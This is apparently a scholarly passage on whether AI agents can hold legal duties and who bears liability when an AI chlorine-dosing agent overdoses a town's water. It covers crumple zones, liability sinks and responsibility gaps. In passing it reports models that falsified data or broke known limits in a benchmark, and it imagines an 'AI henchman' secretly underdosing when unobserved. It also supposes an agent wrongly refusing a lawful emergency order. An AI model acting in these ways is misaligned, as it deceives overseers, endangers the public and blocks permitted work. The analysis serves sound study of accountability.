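Hart's best-known example is a gunman who threatens to shoot someone unless he hands over his money. The victim is obliged to hand it over, since refusing would be foolish, but nobody would say he has an obligation to. A threat is therefore not enough to create an obligation. An obligation also doesn't depend on a threat. A man legally ordered to report for military service still has an obligation to report after he has bribed the police and knows that nobody will come for him. If having an obligation just meant that one would probably suffer for disobeying, it would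 be a contradiction to say that he still has one, and it isn't. Hart added that officials treat a breach as their reason for punishing, which they could not do if the obligation were only a forecast of the punishment.

Diplomatic immunity shows the same separation in practice. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires diplomats to respect the laws of the country where they serve, but bars its criminal courts from trying them. A diplomat who drives drunk in London therefore breaks English law, even though English courts cannot try him. An English court had already made this distinction in *Dickinson v Del Solar* (1930), where a man sued a secretary at the Peruvian legation over a car accident. The secretary's insurer refused to pay, arguing that a diplomat with immunity had no liability to insure. The court held that diplomats are liable for their wrongful acts, although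 nobody can sue them in England unless they submit to the court. The secretary had submitted, so the insurer had to pay.

The diplomat is an imperfect example for the plant's engineers, because he has a liability that the local courts cannot enforce, and his own country can prosecute him or waive his immunity. The chlorine agent has no liability anywhere. Hart's discussion of a game with an official scorer comes closer. Even the scorer's wrong rulings are final, but he still has a duty to apply the scoring rule as well as he can. The players can say that he broke it even if the league cannot penalise him.

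Hart thought that people speak of a rule as imposing obligations when the general demand for conformity is insistent and the social pressure on those who deviate is great. On this account, a rule needs this pressure behind it, but the pressure need not reach everyone the rule covers. Diplomats can have duties under English traffic law because ordinary drivers face fines for breaking it. By the same reasoning, a chlorine limit that binds utilities might also bind an agent that nobody can fine. It is much more doubtful that a rule could impose duties if it applied only to AI agents and no person or organization came under pressure when they broke it.

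Burgess is sceptical of the whole vocabulary of obligation. He treats an obligation as one agent's attempt to induce another to cooperate, which the other may always decline, and authority as only a convention that depends on voluntary compliance. Hart also based law on acceptance, but he meant acceptance by a group, whose members can still criticise someone who ignores its rules. Hart's account suits a water plant better, because an agent that ignores the 4 mg/L limit remains bound by it, and the engineers have grounds to say that it failed.

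### Whether a rule can address an agent

Hart explained obligations by the rules a group accepts rather than by sanctions. Members of the group treat a rule as a standard for everyone and think it is justified to criticize people who break it. He called this attitude the internal point of view. An observer who only recorded traffic could predict that most cars will stop at a red light, but would miss that drivers take the light as a signal to stop.

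The chlorine agent probably doesn't accept anything in this sense, but it could still have a duty, because Hart did not require every subject of a legal system to accept its rules. Officials have to accept the rules that identify what counts as law, while ordinary people may obey out of fear or habit, and a burglar who sees the law only as an obstacle still has a duty not to burgle. Regulators and courts could likewise accept a rule about chlorine agents that no chlorine agent accepted.

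The harder condition is that the rule must be able to guide those it addresses. Hart observed that law works mainly through general standards, which large numbers of people can understand and apply to themselves without an official telling them what to do each time. Gardner makes the same point when he says that a norm can regulate only beings it can guide. The burglar meets this condition because he could treat the law as a reason, even though he doesn't.

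Suppose the regulator sends the plant a notice that lowers the upper limit from 4 to 3 mg/L, except while a crew is disinfecting a repaired main. If the chlorine agent is a simple program that compares a reading with a stored number, someone has to change the number and program the exception, so the notice is in effect addressed to that person. An agent built on a language model might read the notice, find in the maintenance log that a crew is disinfecting a main, and apply the exception without further help, which is much closer to what Hart described.

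The notice's effect on the agent may still not be guidance. Gardner distinguishes a fact that influences someone through his appreciation of it from a fact that merely moves him. Someone who says that depression drove him to harm himself explains his conduct by a cause rather than a reason, as if he were an object. The notice might move the agent in this way, so that it gives a lower dose without appreciating what the words require.

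Engineers can gather some evidence on this by rephrasing the notice, translating it or moving it to the end of a long document, none of which alters what it requires. Then they could make small changes that do alter it, such as replacing "except while" with "including while". If the dose changed only when the meaning did, they would have a reason to say that the agent was responding to the rule. The benchmark result on cheating, in which models falsified data far more often for a journal article than for a grant renewal, suggests that some agents would fail a test like this. Even a perfect score would not satisfy someone who thinks that guidance requires consciousness, but it would shift the argument to whether consciousness matters here.

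The second premise also treats answerability as something an agent either has or lacks. In Gardner's account, babies fall below a threshold of answerability, but an agent above it can be answerable for some actions and not others. A child becomes answerable for more as he understands more of what he is doing. A man with a compulsion may check his door twenty times, and nothing will convince him that it is locked. He is not answerable for the checking, but he is still answerable for most of what he does. Similarly, an AI agent might be able to take a chlorine limit as a reason but be unable to doubt its sensor, whatever the evidence. It could then be a proper addressee of the rule about the limit, but not of a rule to watch for faulty readings.

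Even with answerability in place of liability, the first premise is slightly too strong. Gardner separates the ability to explain oneself from any duty to use it, and he allows that a person may sometimes have a duty to keep his reasons to himself. English jurors, for example, must decide on the evidence, but the law does not require them to give reasons and generally forbids them to reveal their discussions. So a duty requires a holder who could give reasons, but it does not require that anyone ever be entitled to ask for them.

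With these corrections, the critic's argument is that only a being able to answer can have a duty, and that AI agents lack this ability. The argument is sound for a simple program, which holds only a specification. But nobody has established that an agent built on a language model lacks the ability. Most of the argument's appeal comes from the fact that no court can punish such an agent, which is not evidence that the agent is unable to answer.

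### A task for the agent and a duty for the firm

Porter and colleagues can avoid this uncertainty because they give AI systems tasks and reserve duties for people and institutions. Their view is most convincing if the utility has a duty to see that the dose is right, whoever or whatever sets it. Similarly, a parent who leaves a babysitter to cook dinner still has to make sure that the child gets fed, and must find someone else if the babysitter does not turn up.

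One advantage of this division is that the duty falls on the utility, which can respond to a failure by buying a second sensor or replacing the agent. The duty also stays the same when the software firm updates the agent, so nobody has to reassess the agent's mental abilities with each new version. Present law can already work this way, as with the duties that a school or a water company cannot delegate.

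Some failures may be nobody's wrong. Suppose that the utility chose the agent carefully and the firm validated it carefully, but the agent still doubled the dose when any competent technician would have seen that the reading was false. Vicarious liability would have covered a technician's mistake but does not cover the agent's, so the households lose a claim because of a staffing decision in which they had no say.

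This is a serious objection to a firm's duty that requires only reasonable care, but a much weaker one to a duty that requires a result. A legislature could make the utility liable whenever water over the limit leaves the plant. The utility would then sometimes have to pay even though it had taken all reasonable care. People who find that unfair need another way to close the gap.

### Duties without rights

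O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that the law impose duties on AI agents directly. The law would treat an agent as a "legal actor", attributing actions to it and judging whether they violate its duties. A legal person has both rights and duties, but a legal actor needs no rights, so an agent could be a legal actor without being a legal person.

They defend this combination by pointing out that the law already protects infants, people in a coma and even rivers while imposing few or no duties on them. If an entity can have protection without duties, there is no contradiction in one having duties without protection. Whether it should have duties depends on whether it can reason about the law and adjust what it does. They use the example of a knife to answer the objection that an AI system is only a tool. We blame the stabber for a stabbing, but if a knife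 could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

Many legal duties refer to a state of mind, such as knowledge or intent, and O'Keefe and colleagues offer several ways to apply them to software. A court could infer an agent's knowledge from the information someone had put into it, and its intent from its instructions or from the written reasoning that many models produce before answering. They concede that this reasoning may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. Alternatively, the law could drop the mental element for agents and ask whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm. In the Medicare case, a court could then ask what a reasonable person would have concluded after the portal's repeated refusals, without deciding whether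 the agent knew it had no authority.

The proposal is named for what it asks of developers, which is to build agents that treat legal limits as binding even when a user orders or rewards a violation. O'Keefe and colleagues distinguish these agents from "AI henchmen", which serve their user loyally and break the law whenever that benefits the user. The henchman resembles the "bad man" of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only because of what will happen to him if he breaks it. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this figure with Hart's internal point of view. At the plant, a henchman told to save money would go below 0.5 mg/L of chlorine on any night when it predicted that nobody would take a sample. Human agents already work under a restriction similar to the one proposed for AI, since agency law does not require them to obey unlawful instructions.

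They limit these claims in ways that matter for the plant. They have in mind agents that could do anything on a computer as well as a human expert, and they did not think any such agent existed when they wrote. They consider the case strongest for agents that exercise government power and are unsure when to impose the requirement elsewhere. They do not expect agents to obey every law perfectly. As evidence that the aim is realistic, they cite tests in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time. That score is old, and it measures only the ability to apply a rule, which is the smaller part of the problem. The models that broke limits in the later benchmark could mostly recognise their own violations, so they mainly failed to act on the rule.

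A more basic worry is that the agent's duty adds nothing. The enforcement measures that O'Keefe and colleagues discuss all place burdens on people or organisations. They might include legal action against anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an agent that does not follow the law, and a required test before an agent is deployed in government. If we delete the agent's duty but keep these measures, the same people have to do the same things. Gardner would reach the same result by reading the agent's duty as a rule for the people who deal with the agent.

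As O'Keefe and colleagues point out, applying vicarious liability to AI requires being able to call what the agent did wrongful. A duty on the agent would make this possible, and would restore the claim that the households lost when the utility used an agent instead of a technician.

But a legislature can get the same benefit without placing a duty on the agent. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2025 Rhode Island bill that would make developers of certain AI models strictly liable for some injuries to third parties if the model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if done by an adult human of sound mind. The bill uses the human standard as a test without attributing any duty to the model. A similar clause for employers would restore the households' claim. A duty on the agent may still be the simpler way to express the rule, but it is hard to find a result that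 only such a duty can produce.

The precedents are also uncomfortable. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the clearest historical case of beings with legal duties and no rights is that of enslaved people. They reject it as a model and ask whether the law could withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely once the agents mattered in the economy. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for less troubling examples of legal actors without full personhood. One comes from Spanish tax law, which can treat an estate that no heir has yet accepted as a taxpayer, although the estate is not a legal person. However, the estate has property from which to pay the tax, and heirs who will eventually own what is left. The chlorine agent has no comparable backing except the utility and the firm.

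The proposal is still at an early stage. More than forty scholars from law, computer science and related fields met in August 2025 to work on it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) sets out the main ideas from their discussions without claiming a consensus.

### Liability as a practical choice

Some writers set aside whether an agent can really hold a duty or be liable, and ask what happens if we treat it as if it could. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, describing personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities assemble to solve practical problems and can take apart. Someone may have the right to use a piece of land but not to sell it. Similarly, an AI agent might be subject to sanctions without having a vote, or able to make contracts without anyone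 deciding that it is conscious.

Their main precedent is the ship. In maritime law a claimant can sue the vessel itself, and a court can have it arrested and sold to pay the judgment. Courts adopted the practice because ships can do great harm while their owners are far away or hide behind a chain of companies, not because anyone thought ships were conscious. The rule can reach further than ordinary liability. In *The China* (1868), the US Supreme Court held a steamship liable for a collision caused by a pilot whom New York law had required it to take on board, even though the owner had not been free to choose the pilot.

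Leibo and colleagues apply this to an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then harms someone, a court will find no person to hold responsible. Under a rule like the one for ships, the court could seize the agent's funds or have its software "arrested". This requires the agent to have what they call an address, a stable identity through which people can find it and impose consequences on it. An agent could get one by registering with a public authority, as companies do, or by using a cryptographic identifier.

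The same approach can be extended to people. If we hold one another liable because the practice improves behaviour and satisfies victims, and nobody deserves liability in any deeper sense, then there is no difference of principle between a technician and an agent. We should then make the agent liable whenever this has good enough effects. On this view, we do not have to settle what the agent understands. The critic's premises also lose their force, because being answerable is a status we give someone rather than a fact we discover about them.

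If we judge liability by its results, however, there is little reason to make the chlorine agent liable. A threat of sanctions would change the agent's behaviour only if the agent took the threat into account, and a utility that wants a different dose can change the instructions or replace the software. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly say that we need not rely on incentives for something we can design. Other agents would not learn from its punishment unless someone included it in their training or instructions. The households might find some satisfaction in a judgment against the agent, but probably much less than in compensation.

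The households could be compensated only if the agent had money. Suppose the utility gives it a fund of $500,000 and the law makes the agent alone liable. If the overdose does $2 million of harm, the households recover a quarter of their losses, and the utility avoids paying the other $1.5 million it would have owed. Similarly, when a claim is brought against a ship and its owner stays away from court, the claimant gets no more than the ship sells for. But a ship is expensive, so the owner has a strong reason to appear and defend it. A copy of a dosing program may be worth almost nothing, and the utility could abandon it and install another the next day. The law could prevent this by requiring a larger fund or by keeping the utility liable as well, but either way the money would come from the utility and the agent would be liable only in name.

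Gardner would add that such a law creates a fiction, because it describes the charge on the fund as a consequence of a wrong that the agent could not have committed. Leibo and colleagues would not mind, because they judge a way of speaking by its usefulness. But it has to be useful to someone, and a rule that makes the agent solely liable is very useful to the utility. A community that adopts the rule in the belief that the agent has paid for its mistake may not notice that the utility has benefited. Leibo and colleagues' argument is much stronger in the case they discuss, an agent without an owner, because the agent's funds may then be the only money a victim can reach.

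### What the control structure needs

STAMP requires only one of these views, the division between the agent's task and the firm's duty. For each safety constraint, it needs a controller that enforces the constraint, a standard for judging whether that controller has failed, and another controller with the authority and means to intervene. An agent can be the first controller. Its assigned task sets the standard, whether or not the agent obeys, and the layer above enforces it. The analysis does not depend on whether the agent could justify itself or pay, just as it did not for the aircraft's brake computer.

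But it does require the firm's half, which is missing from the plant's documents. Nobody has the duty to see that the dosing as a whole keeps the water within the limits. If the firm, the operator and the agent all did what the list requires and the water still went over the limits, no one would have the job of finding out why. The utility's engineers could fix this by adding a few entries to the list. Two of these use ideas from the other views without their conclusions about duties or liability.

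| New entry | Holder | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-1 | Utility | Duty | See that the dosing keeps the water within the limits, whoever or whatever does it |
| A-3 | AI agent | Task | Refuse any instruction to withhold or alter a reading, and report the instruction to the regulator |
| U-2 | Utility | Duty | Keep a record of which version of the agent controlled the pump, and when |

U-1 gives the layer above the operator something to answer for. It also requires the utility to find another way of setting the dose if the agent cannot do A-1.

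A-3 takes from O'Keefe and colleagues the idea of an agent that serves its user only within the law. It covers the managers who tell the agent to leave high readings out of its reports, an instruction that would otherwise count as a clear task. But O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to follow a broad set of laws by their own reasoning, rather than a few fixed rules programmed in. For a water plant the fixed rules seem better, because an STPA analyst has to work out in which contexts each command or refusal would be unsafe. She can do this for a refusal to hide readings, but hardly for a refusal to do anything the agent considers illegal.

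Suppose the operator learns that sewage has entered the pipes and orders a dose of 5 mg/L for an hour, which the regulator allows in emergencies. An agent that reasons about the law in general may not know of this exception and may refuse. The engineers should therefore let the agent refuse to carry out an order, but never let it stop the operator from setting the dose by hand under O-2. Pilots have more freedom to disobey air traffic control, but they decide knowing that people can question them about it afterwards.

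The record in U-2 gives the agent something like the address that Leibo and colleagues describe. Investigators need this record even if nobody sues the agent, because a firm that updates its software every few weeks may not be able to say which version ignored the rising doses. With it, they could run that version again on the same readings, and the firm could not answer for the accident by pointing to a newer version.

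An agent without an owner could not take over the dosing under these entries, because nobody would hold U-1 or maintain the override. An analyst who found such an agent connected to the pump would treat the missing owner as a flaw in the control structure and have the agent disconnected until a utility became its owner. She would not need a theory of the agent's liability to do this.

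## When liability falls on someone who could not prevent the harm

After the overdose at the water plant, the shift operator is the easiest person to blame because he was on duty and did not use his override. The agent cannot be liable for failing at A-1, so people will look for someone else, and they may settle on a person who could hardly have prevented the harm. They may also find that nobody meets the conditions for blame. Engineers can make both outcomes less likely by checking, when they assign the work, that whoever will answer for a failure has some means of preventing it.

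### Blaming the nearest person

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the comparison to human operators of automated systems, who can end up protecting the system instead. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame for something they barely controlled, and the system keeps its good reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level and had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third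 of the uranium core melted.

Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on "human error". A presidential commission later described problems throughout the organisation, but it too wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that this account leaves out the people who designed the control room and the managers who kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble.

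She argues that automation spreads control among designers, managers and machines while responsibility stays where it was. In the United States, a federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, although the autopilot controls most of a typical flight. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the crew then fails to save the aircraft, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be judged to have failed. Data & Society's *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history of autopilots and cruise control, found a similar focus on human responsibility even as machines replaced human action.

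Operators can also be blamed before the technical cause is known. Elish expects crumple zones to form immediately after a well-publicised accident. Reporters could learn within a day that the plant's operator never used his override, while engineers might need weeks to establish what the sensor was doing. Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in America, rather than court judgments, and a few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is.

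### Suing the easiest defendant

The law can produce a similar result by a different mechanism. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) compare a clinician who uses AI advice to a heat sink, which absorbs unwanted heat from a machine. In their example, a program reads a diabetes patient's electronic records and recommends insulin, and the doctor can accept the recommendation or override it. She may not know that the program is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and its advice may make her doubt her own assessment. Yet English health service guidance requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision and warns that they may be legally accountable for it.

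A patient sues the doctor rather than the developer largely because it is cheaper. A claim against the developer requires proving a defect in an opaque program, which takes expensive experts. Moreover, under the law of England and Wales as Lawton and colleagues describe it, software supplied without hardware does not appear to be a product. A claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and her employer's vicarious liability guarantees a defendant who can pay. But the patient wins only by showing that the doctor was at fault. The doctor could then seek a contribution from the developer, unless the developer has excluded this by contract.

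Fotheringham and Smith, in *Accidental injustice*, likewise think that English courts would probably find clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by a software defect. The Medical Protection Society, which has an interest because it represents doctors, gave a similar warning, according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*. Courts have yet to rule on most of these questions. In the EU, a revised directive counts software as a product, which should make the developer a more attractive defendant.

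*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* points out that a lawsuit can damage the doctor professionally and personally even if her employer pays, and that a developer who never pays has little reason to make its system better than profit requires. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in a serious error can develop depression or post-traumatic stress, and that some take their own lives. Many recover partly by learning what went wrong, which is difficult if nobody can explain the program's error.

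The households' lawyer in the water plant case has a similar incentive. The utility is vicariously liable for the operator's carelessness but not for the dose the agent set, so her easiest way to recover damages from the utility may be to prove that the operator, working a night shift, should have noticed a rising number.

### Many hands

While the operator absorbs the blame, people further from the accident may escape it. One reason is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding the responsible people among many contributors. This problem arose over Uber's decisions before the Tempe crash. According to Ryan and colleagues, the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who introduced the idea, observed that some people then unfairly avoid blame and others unfairly receive it.

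Elish discusses the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine released radiation but showed an error suggesting that it had not, so the technician repeated the dose. The technicians did not become a crumple zone, partly because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. But the manufacturer's programmers and executives had all contributed, and there were so many of them that it was unclear who was responsible.

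Sometimes each contribution is also too small to matter on its own. Ryan and colleagues describe a patient who misses one blood test, which leaves one blank in a medical database. No single clinician's blank noticeably affects an AI model that learns from the database, but thousands of blanks do. At the plant, by contrast, the contract set no interval for cleaning the sensor, and each person who drafted, reviewed or signed it could have corrected that alone. Each may have assumed that another had thought about cleaning.

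### When nobody meets the conditions for blame

In the problem of many hands, responsible people exist but are hard to identify, whereas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) describes harms for which there may be no responsible person. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot, even in principle, predict what the machines will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. Society must then either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot resolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents his argument as a matter of degree, in which people become less responsible as they become less able to control the technology.

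Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) describe a government that can let either officials or an AI system decide who receives financial aid. The system decides alone, and the government cannot reasonably anticipate all its decisions. If the system wrongly refuses someone, it cannot be responsible for the mistake, although an official who made the same mistake would be. On this view, nobody else is fully responsible either.

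Some philosophers reply that responsibility can be traced to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may have no control over the car at the moment of the crash, but he could have chosen not to drink. In the same way, the government chose to install the system. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also holds that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap.

Tracing seems to work to the extent that the people who made the earlier choice could foresee the kind of harm that followed. Nobody at the plant could have predicted the exact dose the agent ordered on the night of the overdose, but anyone could have predicted that the sensor would get dirty and the agent would rely on its readings. The overdose is therefore not a responsibility gap, although it would seem like one to an investigator who looked only at the agent.

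### Whether to welcome a gap

Most writers want to close responsibility gaps. Mainz and colleagues argue that there is at least some reason to welcome them, because it is bad for a person to be responsible for doing wrong. The wrongdoer may face sanctions, blame and guilt, but Mainz and colleagues think being responsible is bad for the person even if no one ever finds out.

To support this, they imagine a parent whose daughter, Anna, is in hospital after a fight with Dora. One of them attacked the other, who only defended herself. Neither can remember the fight, and the video footage has been destroyed, so nobody will ever know who started it. The parent still has reason to hope that it was not Anna. If the parent does have reason to hope this, wrongdoing makes a person's life worse apart from its consequences. An AI system that makes the same number of mistakes as the officials would then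 be better in one respect, since no official would be responsible for the mistakes.

The officials would also lose the good of making correct decisions, but Mainz and colleagues reply that avoiding wrongdoing can matter more. Suppose each correct decision about a job applicant earns 10 points and each wrong one loses 10. Someone who decides two cases correctly scores 20, and so does someone who decides three correctly and rejects a fourth applicant out of racial prejudice. Most of us would rather be the first person, so 10 points must be too small a penalty for the prejudiced decision.

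Ryan and colleagues reject leaving gaps alone. They say they want to keep people out of situations where they could face unfair blame and to learn from mistakes, not to punish individuals. The two positions are strictly compatible, because Mainz and colleagues claim only one reason among others to accept gaps and allow that gaps may be best avoided in most real cases.

The York reply is stronger in practice, however, because the responsibility gap is a benefit only if nobody ends up being blamed. That might be true in the benefits office, where no official works alongside the system any more. But the water plant still has an operator, and if nobody else is responsible, any blame from the public or a lawyer will probably fall on him. A utility that welcomed the gap would therefore expose the operator to the blame that the argument was supposed to spare him. The households would also have no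 one to ask why the harm happened.

### An override that comes too late

Porter and colleagues connect crumple zones and liability sinks to the way organisations assign roles. When an operator is given the job of last safeguard and fails at it, they suggest asking, before blaming him alone, whether the job demanded too much, whether he could practically have acted differently, and whether he understood the situation well enough. An operator who must monitor an automated system and take over when it fails needs time, information and authority, but many such jobs don't provide all three.

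In 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 from Brazil to France. Without the readings, the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to two fairly junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. One of them raised the nose and the aircraft stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and silenced the stall warning. Whenever the pilots lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning sounded again. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

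Elish thinks the pilots had enough information to recover but that the system had left them badly placed to use it. Research on automation had already shown that people's attention drifts and their skills fade when a machine does most of the work. A driver may have far less time than those pilots had. Lawton and colleagues cite US investigators' finding that in many Tesla collisions Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact. Google's self-driving car project decided it could not reasonably solve this handoff problem and stopped designing cars that would need a human to take over in the hardest situations.

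The operator at the water plant has more time, but it helps him only if he knows that something is wrong. The following times are invented. At 22:00 the sensor shows 80% of the true chlorine concentration, and this share falls by 10 percentage points an hour, to 20% at 04:00. The agent keeps the reading at 2 mg/L throughout, so the true concentration reaches the legal limit of 4 mg/L at 01:00 and 10 mg/L at 04:00. Water takes 40 minutes to get from the plant to the first houses.

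The operator needs about 35 minutes to correct the dose after a warning appears. He takes 5 minutes to notice it, 10 to check whether the incoming water has changed, 15 to walk to the sampling tap and test a sample by hand, and 5 to set the dose himself.

| First warning | Time of warning | Chlorine at that time | Dose corrected | Chlorine by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A household's phone call (the plant as built) | 07:00 | 10 mg/L | 07:35 | 10 mg/L |
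| An alarm at twice the usual dose | 01:00 | 4 mg/L | 01:35 | 4.5 mg/L |
| An alarm at 1.5 times the usual dose | 23:20 | 3 mg/L | 23:55 | 3.3 mg/L |

In the plant as built, the agent raises an alarm only if the reading leaves the limits, and the reading never does. Unsafe water reaches the first houses at 01:40, more than five hours before anyone telephones. With an alarm at twice the usual dose, the operator can keep the unsafe water from the houses by closing the outflow, but even without mistakes he finishes only five minutes before it arrives. With the earlier alarm, he corrects the dose more than an hour before the water would reach the limit. The operator is equally competent in all three cases, which differ only in when the engineers arranged for him to hear about the problem.

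His authority was also weaker than it looked. Under O-2 he may override the agent if it malfunctions, and under O-3 he must stop the outflow if the chlorine leaves the limits. He could learn that either condition held only from the display, which depended on the faulty sensor. If he had shut off the town's water at 02:00 because the rising dose looked wrong to him, he would have been acting outside both instructions.

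He may still bear some of the fault, which Porter and colleagues treat as a matter of degree. Under O-1, he had to watch the dose, and it rose by 60% between 22:00 and 01:00. A more alert operator might have wondered why. But nobody had given him a threshold for acting, and he also had to watch the rest of the plant. Under these conditions, O-2 mostly served to show afterwards that a human had been in charge.

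### Pairing tasks with duties

The solution is to pair each of the agent's tasks with a person or firm that has a duty to see it done, and to check before the agent goes into service that this person or firm can carry out that duty. They need the authority to change how the agent works or take it out of use, feedback that would reveal a failure even if the agent did not report it, and the means, such as staff and money, to act on that feedback.

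The duty for A-1 belongs with the utility, as U-1 already states. The plant's engineers might assign it to the operator because he sits next to the agent, but he fails all three checks. He cannot replace the agent, his only feedback comes from the sensor that the agent uses, and he cannot buy a second sensor. Because the utility is a large organisation, the table also names an officer to reduce the problem of many hands.

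| Agent's task | Who must see it done | Authority | Feedback | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-1: set the dose so that the water stays within the limits | The utility, through its plant manager | Can replace the agent or order dosing by hand | Hand samples on every shift, compared with the sensor | Money for a second sensor, and staff who can dose by hand |
| Added to A-1: stop at 1.5 times the usual dose, raise an alarm and ask for a hand test | The utility, through its plant manager | Alone can change the threshold | A log of every alarm and test result | A second person on call at night |
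| A-2: show the dose and the reading, and raise alarms | The software firm, through its head of safety | Can correct the software | A monthly drill in which the utility feeds the agent false readings | Engineers, and a copy of the agent to test |
| A-3: refuse to withhold or alter readings, and report the instruction | The utility, through a compliance officer who does not report to the plant manager | Can inspect every instruction to the agent | The regulator's copies of the agent's reports | Direct access to the regulator |

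Several cells would have been empty before the accident, because nobody compared the sensor with anything, nobody had the power to set a threshold when there was none, and no one outside the software firm tested the alarms. An empty cell means the holder cannot yet carry out the duty, so the utility should fill it or give the task to someone else. If the utility later lets the agent close the valve on the outgoing main, it should first add a row for that task. The agent also depends on work done by others, so F-2 needs a fixed cleaning interval and someone at the utility who checks that the cleaning happens.

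The operator still has a role, but it is smaller and clearer. When the alarm sounds, he tests a sample, and he may set the dose by hand whenever he doubts the reading, without having to show that the agent malfunctioned. If he ignores the alarm, people can fairly blame him, because he had over an hour and a half to act before the water reached the limit.

A plant manager who is named in the table but has no budget can be blamed for harm she could not prevent, just as a junior operator can. If she asks for a second sensor and the utility's board refuses, the engineers should record the refusal and name the board as the holder of that duty until it provides the money. If too many false alarms wake the second person on call, someone will suggest raising the alarm threshold. The manager has to make that decision herself and explain it in the log.

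### The diabetes predictor

Ryan and colleagues did something close to this for their diabetes risk predictor before deployment. The program rates a patient's risk as high or low during a consultation, as an independent second opinion, and does not recommend treatment. But its rating may influence the clinician. A wrong rating may leave a high-risk patient untreated or lead to an unnecessary intervention for a low-risk one.

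The researchers drew diagrams of everyone with a planned part in developing and using the program, including the clinics that had kept the patient records, the software tool makers, the medical device regulator, the body that issues clinical guidelines, the clinician and the patient. They then used guidewords to ask what would follow if a task went wrong. They traced one path from gaps in poorer patients' records, through biased training data, to a prediction opposite to the true one, and then to an incorrect decision by the clinician. The clinician would be answerable for that decision and might be liable.

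Blaming the doctors and nurses who kept the records to treat patients would make little sense, although asking about their habits could help improve the data. The researchers chose the developer to compensate for the bias because its staff could fill in the missing values with statistical methods. In terms of the water plant's table, they had found a weakness in the AI system's task and assigned the correction to a holder who could make it.

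The developer may not succeed completely. If it tells regulators and clinicians what risk remains, they can decide whether to accept it.

The revised diagram still marks the clinician as a possible liability sink. She is better off than before because she knows which patients' ratings to question and can justify disagreeing with the program. But she still makes the decision, and a patient's lawyer would still find her the easiest to sue. Lawton and colleagues favour having AI systems stop recommending treatments. The systems might instead predict how each option would affect a patient's blood tests or risk of a heart attack, and leave the decision to a conversation between doctor and patient. But the diabetes predictor already withholds recommendations, and its clinician can still end up liable for its errors. Lawton and colleagues acknowledge that their alternatives may not remove liability,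 but argue that it becomes fairer when the clinician understands what she is deciding.

Feedback to the developer seems the weakest part of the arrangement. Ryan and colleagues note that nobody can fully understand the effect of some data problems before the program is in use. The developer would therefore need to hear from clinics, perhaps years later, which patients rated low-risk had heart attacks. If the clinics have no duty to send this information, the developer can carry out its own duty only once, before release.

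### Failures that remain

Even with a complete table of pairings, a harm could occur that was nobody's fault. Suppose a factory upstream of the water plant releases a compound that no one has ever found in a river, and it makes both chlorine sensors and the hand test read too low. Everyone does what the table requires, and the town still receives water with too much chlorine. Under U-1, the utility must then find out what happened and change the dosing, but this does not make the plant manager blameworthy.

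The table may even make it harder for the households to recover their losses. Ryan and colleagues point out that engineers write a safety case about future risks, but it becomes evidence in court after an accident. Someone who can show that she followed good practice has a strong defence wherever liability depends on fault. The utility's logs of samples, alarms and drills would be evidence of good practice, so the better it kept them, the weaker a negligence claim would be. Compensation for this kind of accident has to come from strict liability or insurance.

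Pairing does not help much with harms whose causes nobody can reconstruct. If the developer of an opaque diabetes program neglected its task of compensating for bias, a patient who received an incorrect rating would still struggle to prove that the neglect had harmed him.

Learning after deployment raises a similar difficulty, the one that worried Matthias. If the chlorine agent adjusted itself continuously, the version running at the pump would soon differ from the one the firm had validated. The utility can avoid this by letting the agent change only through tested updates, but the agent will then repeat its mistakes until the next update. Some AI systems may be useful only because they keep learning. For those, the duty holder has to monitor the system, be able to stop it quickly, and accept that some of its mistakes will be unexpected.
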